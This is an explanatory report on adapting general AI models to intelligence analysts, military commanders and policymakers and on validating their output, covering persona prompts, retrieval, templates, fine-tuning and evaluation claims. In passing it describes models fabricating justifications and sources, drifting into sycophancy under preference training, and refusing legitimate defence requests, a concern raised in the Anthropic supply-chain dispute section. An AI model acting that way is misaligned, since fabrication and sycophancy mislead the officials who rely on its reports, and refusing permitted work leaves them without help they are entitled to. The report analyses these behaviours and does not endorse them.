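# Adapting AI systems to analysts, commanders and policymakers, and validating what they produce

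## What analysts, commanders and policymakers need from an AI system

Governments and armed forces have begun to give general-purpose AI systems to users such as intelligence analysts, military commanders and the officials who prepare decisions for ministers and presidents. Role adaptation means fitting such a system to one job through written instructions, documents, templates or further training. Validation means checking whether the adapted system is good enough for that job, and whether a particular answer is sound enough to act on. Both depend on someone first defining what the job requires.

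### Language models and decision support

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) so that it better predicts the next word or fragment of a word. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and answer questions. An agent is a model with tools, a memory, and a loop in which it plans and acts over several steps. This is roughly the definition of an agent in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, an essay in War on the Rocks, an American outlet for defence commentary.

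A language model predicts likely text, which is often true but need not be. It can state a falsehood or cite a report that does not exist as fluently as it gives a correct answer. This is usually called hallucination. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warns commanders that language models can also fabricate justifications, so asking a model for its reasons is a weak check on its answer.

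AI systems can also give inconsistent answers. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, asked Microsoft's Copilot which military documents would benefit from summarising, and got a different list when they repeated the conversation on another day. Their Copilot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a model several generations old, so the result shows little about how capable current systems are. But developers still commonly let models choose among likely words partly at random, so two officers who ask the same question may get different answers.

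A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends and leaves the decision to a person. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) include software that tells an officer where the enemy probably is, but exclude software that exerts physical control, such as steering a missile in its final approach. Many decision-support systems use image recognition or statistics rather than a language model. Probasco and colleagues sort the proposed military uses into situational awareness, planning and execution, and prediction, and found vendors selling single products that span all three. They worry most about the all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies units, analyses intelligence, drafts plans and sends commands, because its operators will push it into tasks nobody has tested it for.

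### Three roles and their documents

Each role turns on a document. The table gives the typical case; practice varies between countries and services.

| | Intelligence analyst | Commander | Policymaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | An assessment, which the analyst writes | Courses of action, which a staff writes for the commander | An options paper, which officials write for a minister or president |
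| Question | What is happening, and what will probably happen next? | What should these forces do, and at what risk? | What should the government do, and can it defend the choice? |
| Time | Hours for a warning, months for a long study | Minutes in a fight, days or weeks for a campaign plan | Hours in a crisis, otherwise weeks or months |
| Who answers for a mistake | The analyst and the agency, for the judgement | The commander, for the order and its consequences | The minister or president, to the legislature, the courts and the voters |

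Analysts have to draw conclusions from incomplete evidence. If satellite images show armoured vehicles gathering near a border, the analyst has to say whether this looks like an exercise or preparation for an attack, how sure the agency is, and what new fact would change that judgement. Much of the work beforehand is reading, and AI systems can take over a good deal of it by searching, translating and summarising. They can also challenge analysts' conclusions. Probasco and colleagues report that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, runs a programme called REASON to evaluate and challenge those conclusions. In both uses, the analyst needs to be able to trace any claim to the report behind it and see where the reports disagree. A summary that hides a conflict between two sources is worse than no summary, because the conflict may be the most important thing in the file.

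A course of action is a candidate plan that a commander compares with others before choosing one. Commanders do not usually write these plans themselves, because no one person can keep track of the enemy's position, the state of friendly units, the terrain, the weather and the supply situation as they all change. Each staff section keeps a running estimate, a continually revised judgement about its part of the problem, and the plans draw on these estimates. However, an essay in War on the Rocks on AI and headquarters staffs cites an Army finding that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need, because their staffs present unrefined data without a usable conclusion.

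The same essay describes a two-week trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system produced courses of action in under a minute, 97 percent of them viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. A single vendor had cleaned and translated the data before running its software on the problem. "Viable" meant only that a plan could work given limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. Plans do need to meet that requirement, and people's plans evidently often fail it, but meeting it is little evidence that a plan would succeed against an enemy who reacts, or that its objective was worth the losses. One operator called the output an "80 percent solution", and experienced planners still had to find the hidden assumptions that made some options unworkable. The commander therefore needs feasible plans that differ enough to offer a real choice, with their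 assumptions clearly stated, and must still decide how much risk to accept.

An options paper for a policymaker usually sets out a problem, several possible responses (normally including doing nothing), the cost and legal basis of each, how allies and opponents are likely to react, and often a recommendation. The policymaker may have ten minutes to read it. An option left out of the paper has little chance of being adopted, so omissions matter as much as errors, and options the drafter dislikes need a fair description. Language models draft this sort of prose easily. Judging whether a particular ally would support an option is harder, and the only person who knows may be a diplomat who spoke to that ally last week.

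### How one document becomes another's evidence

The analyst's assessment feeds the commander's plan, and both feed the options paper. In the border example, the analyst writes that an attack within two weeks is unlikely but possible. The planning staff, whose job is to prepare for bad cases, notes "attack possible within two weeks" and builds courses of action around it. The options paper then reports that military planners are preparing for an attack within two weeks. A minister could easily read that as a sign that an attack is coming, although no one has added new evidence or written anything false.

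People left qualifiers out of summaries long before computers, but language models lead to more summarising and so more chances to lose a qualifier. They can also make one error look as if several sources support it. If three offices use the same model on the same files, a detail that the model fabricated can appear in all three documents, and a reader may take the agreement for confirmation. The use of AI-generated reports already extends beyond the armed forces. Pentagon officials have boasted of using AI to generate reports for Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*), and legislators may treat such reports as evidence when making decisions.

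An AI system can also produce a claim that no person wrote. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports a hypothetical case from Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the technology company Broadcom. An organisation gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment status and deployment plans, and someone asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days. The answer is an assessment of military weakness that appears in none of the files. Lee was concerned about secrecy, but the example also bears on evidence, because a commander who receives that answer has no analyst to question about it.

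### What makes a decision high-stakes

Officials and companies often promise special care for "high-stakes" decisions. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* includes contract language saying that the company's models will not take over high-stakes decisions that require human approval. "High-stakes" must be defined before anyone can test a system against such a promise. A decision is high-stakes to the extent that an error would do severe harm, the result would be hard to undo, and few comparable past cases exist.

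Testers have only past cases to work with. Weather forecasters can check thousands of predictions against what happened, but Probasco and colleagues point out that even with long observation, good instruments and well-understood physics, forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead. Data about war are much scarcer, as CSET notes, and human decisions follow no comparable laws. Some uncertainty would remain however much data testers had, just as a thousand tosses can show that a coin is fair without making the next toss any easier to predict.

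A decision to strike a building that may hold a missile launcher meets all the conditions when the system must judge whether civilians are inside. An error kills people who should have lived, and no one can undo it. The United States struck 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign against Iran, according to a Pentagon official cited in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Strikes on that scale may give developers many examples of what a launcher looks like from above, but they give far fewer reliable records of who was inside a given building at a given hour, which investigators often cannot establish afterwards. Comparable cases therefore have to involve the same judgement the system is making.

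Sanctions are a more mixed case. A ban on dealings with a country's central bank can cut off imports of food and medicine and invite retaliation. A government can lift the ban with a signature, but banks and shippers that have left the market may stay away for years. Freezing one company's assets, with a right of appeal, is less severe and easier to reverse. Analysts can compare many past sanctions campaigns, but these differ in target, coalition and purpose, and scholars dispute which of them worked.

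A routine request for spare parts meets none of the conditions. A wrong part wastes money and delays the unit by some days, but the unit can reorder, and supply officers have handled thousands of similar requests. If the request is instead for ammunition for a surrounded unit, the harm from an error becomes severe and irreversible, although there are still many precedents for moving ammunition. The label therefore depends on how the output is used, and can apply even to a logistics form. A decision deserves more checking when the possible harm is more severe or harder to reverse. The number of comparable cases limits how much of that checking can be done in advance.

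### Systems in use in late 2026

The best-documented deployments are American. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, opened a portal called GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with one model, Google's Gemini, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Two months later, the department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported more than one million unique users. In September 2026 a deputy undersecretary, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal and that about half a million did so nearly every day, according to Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (2026). A day later the department's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, spoke of up to 2 million people using it each week, according to MeriTalk's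 *Pentagon Official*. Weekly users cannot outnumber all the people who have ever used the portal, so either one of these figures is imprecise or the two officials were counting different things. Both figures measure adoption and are not evidence that the portal's answers are good.

GenAI.mil mostly helps analysts, commanders and policymakers with drafting. At the end of August 2026 the Department of War added xAI's Grok and ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot. The department's release describes ChatGPT Mil as a tool for document-heavy unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, with chat, files, projects and custom versions that users can set up for their own tasks. Policy staff can use it to summarise guidance and draft papers. Analysts can use it on open sources, but not on the secret reporting that many assessments depend on; Mazol said the department also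 intends to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that early users praised GenAI.mil for memos, slides and award packages, though some doubted that it could do much more. Personnel have also built some 100,000 agents on the platform, so users now do much of the work of adapting it to their roles.

Palantir's Maven Smart System is used closer to the fighting. It combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps for analysts and commanders. Image-recognition software marks possible targets, and another component proposes a weapon for each (Tom's Hardware, *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*). Palantir says that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets (Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*, 2026). Maven had about 50,000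 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to Mazol. An agreement of 1 October opened it to every command in the Marine Corps, which had already replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). Running estimates draw on situation reports, so Maven now handles information at the start of the chain as well as targets at the end.

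Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, is meant for the step between analyst and commander. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn the findings into options within seconds, according to the Department of War's release *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department says the system does not select or strike targets on its own. It also promises testing throughout development and fielding, which suggests the programme is at an early stage. If the system works as described, most of the delay will come from the commander reading the options.

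Less information is public about tools for policymakers' staffs. The Pentagon is moving GAMECHANGER, its search tool for policy documents, onto GenAI.mil, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. MeriTalk reported that an agent built by a Pentagon team for the White House task force on the football World Cup cut the time to write a spot report, a short notice of an event on the ground, from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. NATO acquired a version of Maven in March 2025, but it serves commanders more than ministries. In January 2025, the British government announced Humphrey, a set of tools for its civil servants. One of them, Parlex, searches decades of parliamentary debate so that officials can judge how members are likely to receive a proposal.

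## How a general model is adapted to a role

The people who adapt a model to a role range from an officer who types a few lines of instructions into GenAI.mil to a company that retrains a model on military manuals. They can change the facts the system can draw on, the style of its answers (wording, layout, length and tone), what it leaves out, and which requests it declines. A model can learn to write like an intelligence agency without learning anything the agency knows. A system with excellent sources can still leave a crucial doubt out of a summary, and a reader cannot see the omission from the summary alone.

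### One sighting, three reports

An invented case shows how much reports based on the same facts can differ. At 05:40 a drone films four vehicles under camouflage netting beside a farm, 11 kilometres beyond the border. Image-recognition software labels them rocket launchers, with a score of 0.62 out of 1. Haze blurs the video, and a specialist who watches it thinks they could equally be fuel trucks. The evening before, a villager reported army trucks in the area, but the agency has never used this source and does not know how reliable he is. The neighbouring country has announced an exercise in the district that ends on Friday. A second drone flight at 09:15 shows that the site is empty. A family lives in the farmhouse, 200 metres from where the vehicles stood.

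An office gives this record to one language model with three different sets of instructions. For the analyst, the model writes:

> Four vehicles, probably military, stood under netting 11 km beyond the border at 05:40. They may have been rocket launchers (software score 0.62), but haze obscured the video and fuel trucks would look similar. An untested source reported army trucks nearby the previous evening. An announced exercise ends on Friday and could explain the movement. The site was empty at 09:15. A clear image would show what type of vehicles they were.

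The commander's instructions ask for the threat, its location and the options. This version also draws on one more file, the positions of friendly units:

> Four possible rocket launchers were 11 km beyond the border at 05:40. The site was empty at 09:15, and their present location is unknown. If they are launchers, the forward fuel depot is within range. The options are to search the roads to the south, disperse the depot's stocks, or wait for a better image. There is an occupied farmhouse 200 m from the site.

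The minister gets two sentences in a longer daily summary:

> Rocket launchers may have moved close to the border this week, during an announced exercise. Military staff are considering precautions.

| Fact or doubt in the record | Analyst | Commander | Minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four vehicles, 05:40, 11 km beyond the border | Kept | Kept | Only "close to the border this week" |
| Software score of 0.62 | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
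| Haze, and the specialist's view that they could be fuel trucks | Kept | Only "possible" | Only "may" |
| Villager's report, from an untested source | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| Announced exercise, ending on Friday | Kept | Dropped | Kept without the end date |
| Site empty at 09:15 | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| Family in the farmhouse | Dropped | Kept | Dropped |

None of the three reports contains a false statement. But the commander's report reduces a blurred image, a middling software score and a specialist's rival explanation to the word "possible", so the commander cannot tell whether the doubt is slight or serious. It also omits the exercise, which is the most innocent reason for launchers to be there. The minister learns about the exercise but not that the vehicles have gone, and "may have moved" presents a single sighting as a trend.

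Some of these omissions are sensible, since a minister has no use for a recognition score, but the system's designers still have to decide which omissions are acceptable for each role. It also helps to write every report from the original record. If the office had produced the minister's summary from the commander's report, the model could not have included the exercise, because the commander's report left it out.

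### Instructions and persona prompts

Writing instructions takes fewer resources than any other method. When a user submits a question, the software around the model combines it with other material into one long text. The institution's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, usually come first, followed by any documents, the earlier conversation and the question. The model then generates a continuation of this text. The software inserts the same instructions every time, and the model's weights never change, so deleting the instructions restores the model's original behavior. The instructions add no knowledge beyond what they contain, but they strongly affect the style of the output and what it leaves out. A single line asking for threat, location and options was enough to make the model leave the exercise out of the commander's report.

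An instruction can describe the work, for example "give a confidence level for each judgement and name the source behind it", or it can describe the worker, as in the persona prompt "you are a senior intelligence analyst". Personas are popular because they are short and resemble the way people assign work to each other. But a job title gives the model no new intelligence or method, and at most steers it towards things it already learned.

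Early tests found that personas did not make models more accurate. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2024) tested models from four open families on 2,410 multiple-choice questions, using 162 personas, 112 of them occupations. No persona significantly improved accuracy over using none. Picking the best persona for each question afterwards raised accuracy, but with 162 attempts, one will often be right by luck. The paper's methods for predicting the best persona in advance often did no better than choosing at random.

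Those models are now old, but later work also gives little reason to expect personas to improve recall of facts. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested 12 personas on six models. On MMLU, the exam-style test from which Zheng and colleagues took their questions, accuracy fell from 71.6 percent without a persona to 68.0 percent with a very short one and 66.3 percent with a long one. In one example, a model correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice as 35 in 36, but got the same problem wrong when given a "math" expert persona. Personas raised scores for extracting information from a text and for science questions. Hu and colleagues think that the science persona added no facts, and that the language model grading the answers rewarded a tidier format.

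A similar exchange appears in open-ended questions. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions in six fields, including medicine, finance and law. It answered each one under four conditions:

- with no role
- with a generic expert role
- with one of 38 detailed roles, chosen by a search for similar text
- with a detailed role that another model picked from the search's shortlist

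A judge model then graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, with the condition hidden. The average score was 4.39 with no role and 4.38 with a role from the shortlist. Adding the role raised expert depth from 3.64 to 3.92, but lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55 and accuracy by 0.05. Answers with a shortlisted role scored about 0.03 points higher than those with no role when the user wanted advice, and about 0.12 lower when the user wanted an explanation. A minister who asks how a sanctions regime works may therefore get a deeper but less clear answer from a system that has been given a role. The questions were synthetic, and a judge model can score length and jargon as expertise, so the gain in depth is less certain than the loss in clarity.

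*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including the newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on real chat requests in which users had assigned a role. Each request was run with and without the role. Both versions included the same checkable requirements, such as a fixed number of sentences or a set closing phrase, and a program checked whether the answer met them all. The share of answers that did was 17 to 30 percentage points lower with the role in every model, falling from 78 to 58 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 75 to 58 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Expert depth rose by 8 to 20 points in six of the models but hardly changed in Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

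This seems to contradict Hu and colleagues, who reported that personas help with format. The results probably differ because format was measured differently. A judge model can give an answer a higher score for looking well organised, whereas a program counts the sentences.

Ji and colleagues also looked for specific claims that nothing in the conversation supported. In the largest Qwen model they tested, about 7 percent of responses with a persona failed this check, most often because of an unsupported statistic or a named institution. Six of the eight models did slightly worse on this check with a persona. The effect disappeared after the researchers adjusted for length, so personas seem to add unsupported claims mainly by making answers longer, though readers still have more of these claims to catch.

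An institution that wants sourced judgements and confidence levels should therefore ask the model for them directly and use software to check that the output includes them. This is an inference from studies of general tasks, since none of the studies was designed around intelligence assessments or military plans.

### Retrieval from institutional documents

Retrieval gives the model documents that were not in its training data. Software first cuts the institution's files into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a user asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and adds them to the prompt that the model uses to write its answer.

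EdgeRunner, a system for running models on military laptops and other local devices, has a typical interface. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, its makers, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), show a user selecting a document, asking a question and receiving an answer with links to the source passages. Their cost estimates assume that the model receives about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of retrieved text per question, which is perhaps three pages out of a whole library.

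Retrieval changes the knowledge available for one answer without changing the model's weights. If a clearer image of the four vehicles arrives, the system can use a report on the image as soon as someone files it, and the office can delete a report that turns out to be wrong. The links also let the analyst trace a claim to its source. The model can still misrepresent the retrieved passages, and retrieval has little direct effect on willingness.

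The search is a weak point, because a passage can resemble a question without helping to answer it. Xiao and colleagues saw a mild form of this when similarity search alone often found a role that was close but not quite right. Adding a model to choose from the shortlist raised the average score from 4.35 to 4.38.

A miss in an intelligence file can matter much more. The question "are there rocket launchers near the border?" closely matches the software's label but may not match the specialist's note, which mentions only haze and fuel trucks. The answer could then cite a real document for every statement and still omit the main reason for doubt.

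### Output templates

A template sets an answer's headings, their order, the permitted confidence phrases and the maximum length. Some systems include the template in the instructions. Others enforce it by blocking, at each step, any next token that would break the format. Enforcement can guarantee that the confidence field contains an approved phrase, but not that the evidence supports it. The template also needs an entry for "not known", because a model limited to "low", "moderate" and "high" has to produce one of them even when it has no basis for any.

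Templates leave the model's knowledge and weights unchanged. They mainly affect the style of a report and what it leaves out, and an omission caused by a template recurs in every report. The commander's format had no place for other explanations, so the report left out the exercise, and the next day's report would too. An extra heading would restore it and would add only a line.

When a template is given only as an instruction, the model may follow some parts better than others. In the study by Ji and colleagues, personas reduced compliance most for rules about the text's content and much less for rules about its outer structure. So a report can have all the right headings while the text under them breaks the rules about content.

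### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the model's training on selected examples, each pairing a request with a good answer. As in the original training, a program adjusts the weights a little at a time, here to make the good answers more likely. After enough examples, the model gives similar answers without being instructed to. It is hard to trace a fact the model has learned to a particular example, and if a manual goes out of date, the institution usually has to train the model again or supply the new text through retrieval.

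Fine-tuning can alter all four things at once. Style is usually the easiest to teach, because every example can show it, while a particular fact may appear only a few times. Scale AI built Defense Llama on Meta's open Llama model, aiming to teach it both style and facts. According to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025), its training material includes military doctrine, international humanitarian law and policies in line with US defence guidelines. Its answers match the style and tone of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, but that doesn't show that its judgements are as good as the agencies' own.

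Training can also be limited to cases where a persona helps. In PRISM, a system built by Hu and colleagues, the model answers questions with and without an expert persona, compares each pair of answers, and keeps the cases where the persona helped. The researchers then train a small add-on set of weights on those cases, with a switch that turns it off for other requests. They report better style and safety with no loss of accuracy on knowledge tests. However, the model selects its own training examples, so flaws in how it compares answers can carry over into the added weights.

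### EdgeRunner 20B and the claim of parity

EdgeRunner 20B is the most fully described military example in this group. FitzGerald and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI built it from gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. They wanted it to run on a soldier's own machine because an enemy can destroy a data centre or cut the network, and security rules keep classified material off public networks.

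They trained it on 1.6 million synthetic records, meaning questions and answers that other language models had written from military documents and websites. The pipeline that produced them had three stages:

1. A language model summarised each document, which the software had already split into chunks.
2. A different model read each chunk together with the summary and wrote several questions and answers about it. The summary helped because an isolated chunk often lacks context.
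3. Another model checked each pair. It passed good pairs, rewrote those with small faults such as bad formatting, and discarded the rest.

The company completed more than 40 full training runs, which show how easily fine-tuning can harm a model. Three of the runs differed only in the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. On the infantry test, the run with the lowest rate made 35 percent more errors than the final model. The run at five times that rate made 163 percent more errors than the final model, and the run at ten times made 515 percent more.

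FitzGerald and colleagues then compared the finished model with GPT-5 on four new test sets, at three settings for how much the models reason before answering. Neither model had a system prompt, and a judge model marked the answers. In the table, a win means that EdgeRunner 20B made significantly fewer errors than GPT-5 at the same setting.

| Test set | Items | Who wrote it | Low | Medium | High |
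|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms (mainly infantry) | 180 | AI-assisted; three Army officers checked it | Tie | Tie | Win |
| Combat medic | 446 | AI-assisted; three Army officers checked it | Tie | Tie | Loss |
| Cyber operations | 142 | A former Army cyber expert, without AI | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | AI-assisted; three Army officers checked it | Loss | Win | Win |

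That makes three wins, two losses and seven ties. The paper's title claims "military task parity with GPT-5". Newer models such as GPT-5.4 have since superseded GPT-5, so the result no longer shows how a small military model compares with the best available. The reasoning behind the claim still matters because other suppliers can make the same argument.

A tie here means only that the test did not detect a difference. On the cyber questions at the medium setting, EdgeRunner 20B made 39 percent more errors than GPT-5, and on the medical questions it made 32 percent more. Both count as ties because the question sets are so small that gaps of this size could be due to chance, though they could also be real.

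All seven ties come from the three smaller sets. The 5,000-item set produced none, even with gaps of only about 5 percent, because a large set can reveal small differences. To show parity, the company would have had to decide beforehand how large a difference matters to a medic or an infantry officer, then show that the true difference is probably smaller.

With twelve comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold, one of the significant wins or losses could easily be due to chance. The largest significant gap was in medicine, where mistakes can kill. EdgeRunner 20B made about 69 percent more errors than GPT-5 on the medical questions at the high setting.

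How much that matters depends on the absolute scores, which the company withholds. With 69 percent more errors than GPT-5, EdgeRunner 20B would get less than 2 percent of the medical questions wrong if GPT-5 gets 1 percent wrong, but about half of the questions wrong if GPT-5 gets 30 percent wrong. The published figures fit either case, and a commander deciding whether medics should carry the system needs to know which is true.

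The company also keeps the questions secret, citing national security, though American service members and civil servants can ask to audit them. Secrecy helps by preventing other developers from training on the answers, but it also means outside researchers cannot judge whether the questions resemble what medics and officers ask, or whether the marking is fair.

The way the company built the tests may also favour its own model. The three AI-assisted sets came from the pipeline that produced the training data, with substantially different prompts. FitzGerald and colleagues removed exact and close matches between the test and training items, which prevents the model from repeating memorised answers. But the model still has the advantage of being trained on 1.6 million similar items, probably from similar documents. All three of its wins came on these sets. On the cyber test, which a person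 wrote from scratch, EdgeRunner 20B had no significant win and made more errors than GPT-5 at two of the three settings. The cyber test has only 142 questions, so this is weak evidence that the shared pipeline helped.

FitzGerald and colleagues also checked whether the military training had damaged general ability. Across six public tests at three settings, they found one significant decline from the original model, in school mathematics at the low setting. This is reassuring, though the tests may have missed other declines.

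### Training on users' preferences

Preference training uses people's judgments of answers instead of example answers. Users see two answers to the same request and pick the better one, or mark a single answer up or down. The developer then adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. Some developers first train a separate model to predict users' choices, then use its scores to train the main model.

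This method can change a model's tone, the length of its answers and what it leaves out, without adding facts. It can also make the model more or less likely to decline requests. The outcome depends on what users notice when they choose between answers. If a planning staff short of time keeps picking brief, firm answers, the model will gradually drop its qualifiers, although no one asked for that. Users may also reward agreement, which is one cause of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to think.

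The qualities a developer asks people to compare therefore matter a great deal. Ji and colleagues had a judge model choose between answers with and without a persona, one quality at a time, for six of their models. The persona version won 66 to 76 percent of the comparisons on expert depth, but only 22 to 36 percent on avoiding unsupported specifics. Asking only "which is better?" would combine those two judgments, and a busy user notices depth more easily than a missing source. An intelligence agency could instead have its analysts compare answers separately on sourcing, treatment of doubt and readability.

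### Limits on tools and data

The software around a model also controls which files and tools the model can use. When a user signs in, the software can look up that person's permissions and let the model search only the permitted files. If the model tries to use a tool, for example to send a message or order supplies, the software can check the action against a list and block it or hold it for a person to approve.

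These limits affect what the system can know and do without changing its weights or style, and they are more dependable than written instructions. Even without a persona, the models that Ji and colleagues tested met all the checkable demands in a request only 75 to 89 percent of the time. An instruction such as "do not use the personnel files" is therefore too weak if the model can open those files. Software that blocks access to them works whether or not the model follows the instruction, although the software can still have faults.

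Limits on what the system can read also cause omissions. The commander's report mentioned the fuel depot only because the system could read the file of friendly unit positions. Without that file, the model would have written an equally fluent report that left out the depot, and nothing in the text would have shown the omission. The software can reduce this problem by listing under each answer the collections it searched and those it could not search.

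File-by-file permissions may not be enough either. They would not have prevented the Broadcom executive's example, in which maintenance, supply and deployment records combined into an assessment of military weakness that none of them contained. A laptop with no network connection gives stronger protection against leaks, but the report of the noon image is not available on it until someone loads it.

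### Willingness to answer and suppliers' terms

Whether a system answers a request depends on the model's training, the institution's instructions and any separate filters on requests or answers. Developers train general models to refuse some requests from the public, and those refusals can obstruct offices that routinely deal with weapons and attacks. An analyst may need to translate a captured explosives manual, for instance. FitzGerald and colleagues argue that refusals suited to consumers need "significantly different treatments" in defence. They were preparing to test how often their models refuse requests, and they say the models must still respect the laws of armed conflict and the rules of engagement.

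Instructions can also change how willing a model is to answer. Hu and colleagues found that giving models the persona of a safety monitor raised the share of hostile prompts they refused on one test from 53 to 71 percent. Further training can also change refusals unintentionally, so an institution that adapts a model should test them again. A lower refusal rate is not evidence of accuracy, because the model may answer badly the questions it used to refuse.

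A supplier's terms of use also set legal limits on how a model is used, and in 2026 such limits led to a public dispute. In March, the Department of War declared Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on keeping certain contractual limits on government use. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. A court in California ruled for Anthropic in August, but a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation in September by two votes to one, and Anthropic has challenged that ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

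The appeals court treated a model's refusals as a matter of military reliability. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that it feared loss of life if a model refused during an operation. Anthropic later resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority still concluded that Claude's training could constrain the Department of War's operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after deployment, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

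A contract may therefore permit a use that the model has been trained to refuse, or forbid one that the model would carry out. The two sides can rewrite a contract in a day, but changing a trained refusal takes technical work and new tests.

Changing suppliers takes even longer, because instructions, templates and workflows that suit one model may not suit another. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion piece in a student newspaper, reports that Pentagon users resisted giving up Claude and expected recertification to take 12 to 18 months.

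## What counts as a good output for each role

When an office moves to a new model, it has to decide what the replacement must do well, and accuracy alone is not enough. An intelligence assessment is accurate if its judgements fit the evidence and prove correct. A course of action is a proposal, which can't be true or false, so a commander needs to know whether the forces can carry it out, whether it is lawful and whether it would work against an enemy who tries to defeat it. An options paper can mislead a minister by leaving out the best option, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

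### Analysts and Directive 203

American intelligence agencies grade their analysis against Intelligence Community Directive 203, which followed inquiries into the 9/11 attacks and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. The agencies set its standards in 2007, and the Director of National Intelligence reapproved them in 2015 and 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*, a page on the intelligence community's website.

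Under ODNI's *ICD 203, Analytic Standards* (2015), analysis must be objective, independent of politics, timely and informed by all available sources. It must also meet nine standards of tradecraft, the working methods of analysis. Seven of them apply directly to the invented sighting of four vehicles at a farm:

| Standard | What it requires in the farm case |
|---|---|
| Describe the quality of the sources | Explain that the villager is untested and that haze blurred the video |
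| Explain the uncertainty | Name the haze as the main reason for doubt, and a clear image as the remedy |
| Keep evidence apart from assumptions and judgements | Four vehicles under netting is evidence. "Probably military" is a judgement, which may depend on the assumption that civilians don't use camouflage netting |
| Assess alternatives | Consider fuel trucks, and launchers taking part in the announced exercise |
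| Argue clearly and logically | Open with the main judgement and include the evidence against it |
| Explain any change | Point out if yesterday's report called the district quiet |
| Make accurate judgements | Commit to a view on what the vehicles probably were |

The other two cover relevance to the reader and the use of maps and charts.

Under the accuracy standard, analysts must not dodge a difficult judgement to reduce the risk of being wrong. A model that answers "launchers or trucks, it is hard to tell" fails this requirement, even though its answer cannot be wrong. The reader should also receive the message the analyst meant to send. The minister's summary in the farm case fails this second requirement because it makes one sighting look like a trend.

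The directive requires each agency to grade its own products against these standards, and ODNI has a rating scale for doing so. John Borek and Seth Marcotte used that scale to grade text from Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, and compared the results with human analysts' work. According to the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026), the models struggled to describe source quality, express uncertainty and separate facts from assumptions and judgements. They scored best on considering alternatives, relevance and clear argument. The university's summary gives no scores or model versions, so readers can't tell from it how weak the models were or whether newer ones have improved.

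The pattern is plausible. A model can write a clear argument from the prompt alone, but to judge the villager's reliability it would need his past record, which the prompt may not contain. The high marks for alternatives call for some caution. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that generative models create many convincing but wrong hypotheses, so a grader who rewards the number of alternatives may reward explanations that a specialist would dismiss at once.

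A wider review, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), reached a harsher conclusion. It criticises researchers for treating a drafted report as verified intelligence, which needs traceable claims, confidence levels that match the real odds, visible disagreements between sources and an analyst's check. None of the papers it reviewed showed a language model fully meeting this standard. One paper tested models on three stages of cyber analysts' work: triage, deep search and report drafting. The models could produce structured drafts, but none wrote reports that analysts would accept on complex questions such as who was behind an attack.

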